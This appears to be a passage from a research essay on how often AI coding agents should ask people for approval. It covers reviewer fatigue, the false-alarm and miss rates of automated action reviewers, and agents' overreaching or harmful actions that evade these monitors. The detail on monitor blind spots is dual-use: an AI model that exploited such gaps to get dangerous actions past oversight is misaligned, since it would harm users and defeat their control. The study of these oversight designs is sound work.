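In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of carelessness in 10,104 comments from the same reviews. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code and whether they suggested an action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience, and the comments did not get shorter. Reviewers who still commented apparently wrote in as much detail as before, but those who skim the code and approve it may leave no comment to analyse.

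A language model that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers did detect a change. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but different reviewers changed in different ways. These changes may have nothing to do with attention, since people write about different things when they review different code. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so monitoring reviewers' language would probably not give a project early warning.

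Planting known faults in some submissions would test this more directly. Reviewers who had stopped reading would miss more of the faults as they gained experience, while reviewers who had rightly come to trust better code would still catch them.

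## How many needless requests an agent could make before people discount them

Nobody seems to have measured how many needless requests people will accept from an agent before they stop reading them, but the alarm experiments suggest some possible figures. For an agent, PPV is the share of requests that a person ought to refuse, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV needless requests for each justified one.

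| Candidate PPV | Needless requests per justified one | What people did in alarm experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Responded to nearly every alarm without checking |
| 0.5 | 1 | A third ignored nearly all alarms that they couldn't check |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 3 | Often responded slowly |
| 0.1 | 9 | Checked almost every alarm if checks were easy and workload was low |

All of these results come from short laboratory sessions, and the groups at 0.7 and 0.5 had only 11 and 12 people. Some of the results also apply poorly to AI agents.

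The figure of 0.7 is the least useful. Participants complied with alarms at that level without looking. For an agent's requests, that would mean people refusing them unread. If 70% of an agent's requests deserve refusal, the agent should drop those actions and find another way instead of asking. The 70% figure from research on imperfect aids doesn't help either, because it describes overall accuracy.

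At 0.5, participants lost as much by responding needlessly as by missing a fault, so ignoring the alarms was reasonable. Someone whose own files are at risk has more reason to check an agent's request. The 0.25 to 0.4 range is for slow responses, which matter little when the agent waits for an answer, and a person who has stopped taking requests seriously will probably approve them faster.

The figure of 0.1 comes from the situation most similar to an agent's request, since people could check before deciding. But it is optimistic for agents, because commands are harder to check than the chemical plant's containers, and even with the containers, people who had a third task ignored most alarms.

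The experiments with agents by Anthropic and Yan don't settle the matter, because neither set out to vary PPV.

People could reasonably accept far more needless requests than the table suggests. Suppose that reading a request takes 10 seconds and a harmful action destroys eight hours of work. If reading always reveals the danger, reading requests saves time overall at any PPV above about 0.035%. If reading reveals only 30% of dangers, the threshold rises to about 0.12%. People who stop reading at a PPV of 1% are therefore probably acting from habit or underestimating the harm.

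PPV also depends on who decides which requests deserve refusal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. An agent that asked about all 125 would have a PPV of 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's standard and 64% by the cautious reviewer's. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

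### The false-alarm rate that each target allows

Let b be the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous, H the share of dangerous actions that trigger a request, and F the share of harmless actions that do. Setting the PPV equal to a target P and solving for F gives

$$F = \frac{bH(1-P)}{P(1-b)}$$

The agent then makes bH/P requests per action. With a hit rate of 0.9, the targets allow these false-alarm rates:

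| Target PPV | F if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous | Requests per 1,000 actions | F if 1 action in 100 is dangerous | Requests per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04% | 1.3 | 0.39% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 1.8 | 0.91% | 18 |
| 0.25 | 0.27% | 3.6 | 2.7% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 9 | 8.2% | 90 |

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them dangerous, could therefore ask about nine times a day at the lowest target.

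The base rate matters much more than the hit rate because it can vary tenfold or more between agents and tasks. It should also fall as developers make agents safer, which will make the same detector's requests less credible.

### Error rates of automated reviewers

Some companies already use a second model to judge an agent's actions. If that model decided when to ask a person, the PPV of the requests would depend on its error rates.

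Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code reviews actions in two stages. A fast filter that errs on the side of blocking checks each action, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

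The miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In later tests with synthetic attacks, Anthropic cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%, but it warns against treating that as the rate on ordinary work.

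Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got very different results by choosing harder cases. They gave the agent tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The reviewer saw 160 actions, and it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. It therefore flagged harmless actions slightly more often than dangerous ones, which made a flag worthless as a warning on these cases. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't claim that it contradicts the company's figures.

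OpenAI tested Auto-review, its reviewer for the programming agent Codex, on internal requests that users had approved in March 2026, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right every time, its false-alarm rate on these requests was 0.9%, but some users may have approved dangerous actions by reflex. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article on configuring Codex, gives OpenAI's hit rate for overreaching actions as 90.3%, based on synthetic cases.

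The PPVs below are calculated from these rates, with the base rate taken among the actions that each reviewer sees.

| Reviewer and test | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | PPV if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | PPV if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% | 68% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | 70.3% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
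| Auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% | 9% | 50% |

On ordinary work, the better reviewers could roughly meet a PPV target of 0.1 if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, or 0.5 if 1 in 100 is dangerous. Both rows for ordinary work combine false-alarm rates from real use with miss rates from a different set of actions, so the true PPVs could be quite different.

Neither company publishes the PPV of the requests that reach people. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and tries something else. According to Anthropic, the system sends a request to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Three blocks in a row would be strong evidence of danger if the reviewer's errors were independent, but one misunderstanding of the user's instructions could easily cause all three.

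We can infer little about PPV from counts of blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every session consisted of 26 harmless actions.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to raise PPV is to ask only about the most suspicious actions, but this misses some dangerous ones. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous and auto mode's fast filter alone decided when to ask, people would get about 8,585 requests per 100,000 actions, 93 of them about dangerous actions. With both stages, they would get about 483 requests, 83 of them about dangerous actions.

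The second stage loses ten dangers and removes about 8,100 requests, which would take more than 22 hours to read at 10 seconds each. The second stage would also make the agent safer overall if people refused at least 13% more of the dangerous requests when they had fewer to read, for example 45% instead of 40%. A gain of that size seems plausible when the number of requests falls by a factor of nearly 18, though nobody has measured it.

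Developers can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and have it ask only when it needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI says that Codex with a sandbox and Auto-review stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. A sandbox raises the base rate of dangerous actions among those that still need review. Judging from OpenAI's figures, only about 8% of actions needed review. If that 8% included all the dangerous actions, an overall base rate of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 78, and Auto-review's PPV would rise from 9% to about 57%.

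That assumption is generous, because harm can also happen inside the permitted area. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project without review. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were such edits. Agents often edited a file directly when the usual command was unavailable, and on clean-up tasks the system missed 92.9% of dangerous actions.

Anthropic did not find that fewer requests led to more harm. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

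### Approving plans instead of single actions

Grouping actions raises PPV without a better detector. If a plan contains k actions and each is dangerous with probability b, independently of the others, the chance that the plan contains at least one danger is

$$1-(1-b)^k$$

If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about 2% of 20-action plans and about 10% of 100-action plans contain a dangerous action. An agent that asks about every 100-action plan would therefore meet the lowest candidate target, because about 10% of its requests would involve a real danger. Users also reject plans far more often than single requests.

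Dangers are harder to spot in a plan than in a single request. The reader has to find one bad step among 100, and the agent may not yet have chosen the exact command when it writes the plan. "Delete the old build files" is a sensible step that becomes harmful only if the agent later picks the wrong folder. Suppose people would spot 40% of dangers in single requests that they read carefully, but only 15% in plans. They would then catch more dangers by reviewing plans only if they carefully read fewer than three in eight of the single requests. Reviewing plans is probably a good way to catch a bad approach, but catching a mistake in carrying out the plan requires a check at the time.

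### Showing what a command will do

An agent could ask fewer needless questions if it knew a command's effects beforehand. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a project. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means.

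Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there and records which files it changes and which network connections it attempts. An automated reviewer then reads a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers tested this on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them a tool that the command ran secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The reviewer blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and in 1.0% with it. The report also reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. When a model only predicted the effects, that share fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

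The improvement is large, but the researchers built the benchmark around hidden effects, where such a report should help most. The 1.0% is also one task in 102, and its 95% interval, from about 0.2% to 5%, is too wide to establish whether the system would meet the false-alarm rates in the table above.

No people took part in Wu and colleagues' study. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the consequences, but a tired person might use the report badly. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a weaker model, the model blocked far fewer harmless tasks (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm did not fall (33.3% with the report, 25.5% without).

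Running commands first adds little time, about half a second for each approved command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. The bigger drawback is that a snapshot can't undo anything outside the sandbox, such as a sent email. The researchers therefore switched off the network, which many real tasks need.

### Grading requests and adding tests

Graded requests would let people concentrate on the actions most likely to be dangerous. Auto mode could make a strong request when both of its stages flag an action and a weak one when only the fast filter does. For the 100,000 actions above, the strong requests would have a PPV of 17%. The roughly 8,100 weak requests would include ten dangerous actions, a PPV of 0.13%, barely above the base rate of 0.1%.

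People would have little reason to read those weak requests, so this detector would do better without a weak level, though it would then miss the ten dangers.

A company can also raise PPV by adding test requests, which propose an action that the person should refuse and the system will never carry out. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest inserting such requests periodically to measure how many a reviewer catches. They would also measure how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. Under their scheme, if the records show that people approve by reflex, a bank could no longer describe the agent as working under human approval of each material action.

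Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which one deserves refusal. Adding ten tests that also deserve refusal raises the PPV that people experience from 1% to 10% and adds 10% to their reading time. Hsu and colleagues propose tests for measurement and give no data on attention, so it is unknown whether the tests would keep people reading. If people learn to recognise the tests, they may refuse only those. Even if they can't, someone who knows that most bad requests are tests has less reason to fear approving a bad one.

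Tests also give only a rough estimate of any one person's catch rate. If a reviewer catches ten of 20 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. A company could get a more precise estimate sooner by pooling results across a team, but the average can hide a few people who approve everything.

### A simulation of tired reviewers

Turan simulated what happens when each request makes the reviewer less reliable. A language model scored the risk of the 125 actions, and the agent asked about those above a threshold. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous request was

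$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. A dangerous action goes ahead if the agent doesn't ask about it or the reviewer approves it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the agent always asks |
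|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking about everything was less safe than asking about only some actions. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, each extra request about a dangerous action could only improve safety.

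The percentages mean little, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and the model scored them poorly. It is also unrealistic to assume that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The curve depends only on how many requests the reviewer has seen, not on PPV. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so even an agent that asked about everything had a PPV of 66%. A cry-wolf effect should be weak at that level. The simulation therefore supports limiting the number of requests, whatever share of them is needless.

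### An experiment that would measure tolerance

To find out whether people tire of requests or stop believing them, an experiment has to vary the number of requests and their PPV separately. Developers could be randomly assigned to one of four groups and work with an agent on realistic projects for several weeks. The experimenters would plant the dangerous requests and make sure approving one did no damage.

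| | 50 requests a week | 500 requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 2% | 1 dangerous, 49 needless | 10 dangerous, 490 needless |
| PPV 20% | 10 dangerous, 40 needless | 100 dangerous, 400 needless |

If the number of requests is the problem, people who get 500 a week should catch a smaller share of the dangers at both PPVs. If disbelief is the problem, people at a PPV of 2% should do worse even with 50 requests a week. The experimenters would also need to record how many needless requests people refuse, since someone who refuses everything would otherwise look vigilant. Reading times, and whether people opened the affected files, would help show who had checked.

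The experiment needs many participants because one group gets only one dangerous request a week. With a single dangerous request per person, each group needs about 370 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 17% and 10%. Planting more dangerous requests would give more data but would raise the PPV, which the experiment needs to keep low.

The timing of a trial needs as much care as its groups. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. In many trials, researchers randomise whether to show the advice in each case. This biases the result if behaviour carries over from one case to the next, because nobody in the trial gets the advice every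 time. The problem is worse for confirmation requests, because PPV is calculated over a whole series of requests and can't vary from one request to the next.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a study design in which some people get the advice throughout, some never get it, and others start or stop at staggered dates. The *immediate effect* is the change when people first get the advice, and the *habituation effect* is the further difference between them and people who have had it all along. To apply this design to an agent's requests, some developers would move from a PPV of 20% to 2% in week five, while others would have 2% from the start.

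Suppose that in week five, people who have always had a PPV of 20% refuse 40% of dangerous requests, people who have just moved from 20% to 2% refuse 36%, and people who have had 2% for all five weeks refuse 15%. Lowering the PPV would then have an immediate effect of 4 percentage points, and habituation would account for another 21. Experience of the agent or the project couldn't explain the difference, because all three groups have the same amount of both. Moving some people from 2% back to 20% would show whether their attention recovers.

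Staggered dates split the participants into more groups, which makes each estimate less precise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of alert fatigue, their design estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when fatigue was at its strongest and there were about 5,800 people or more. A single switching date would need fewer people and could still separate the two effects. If the groups at 2% and 20% then differed, a second trial could test PPVs in between to find where people begin to stop reading.
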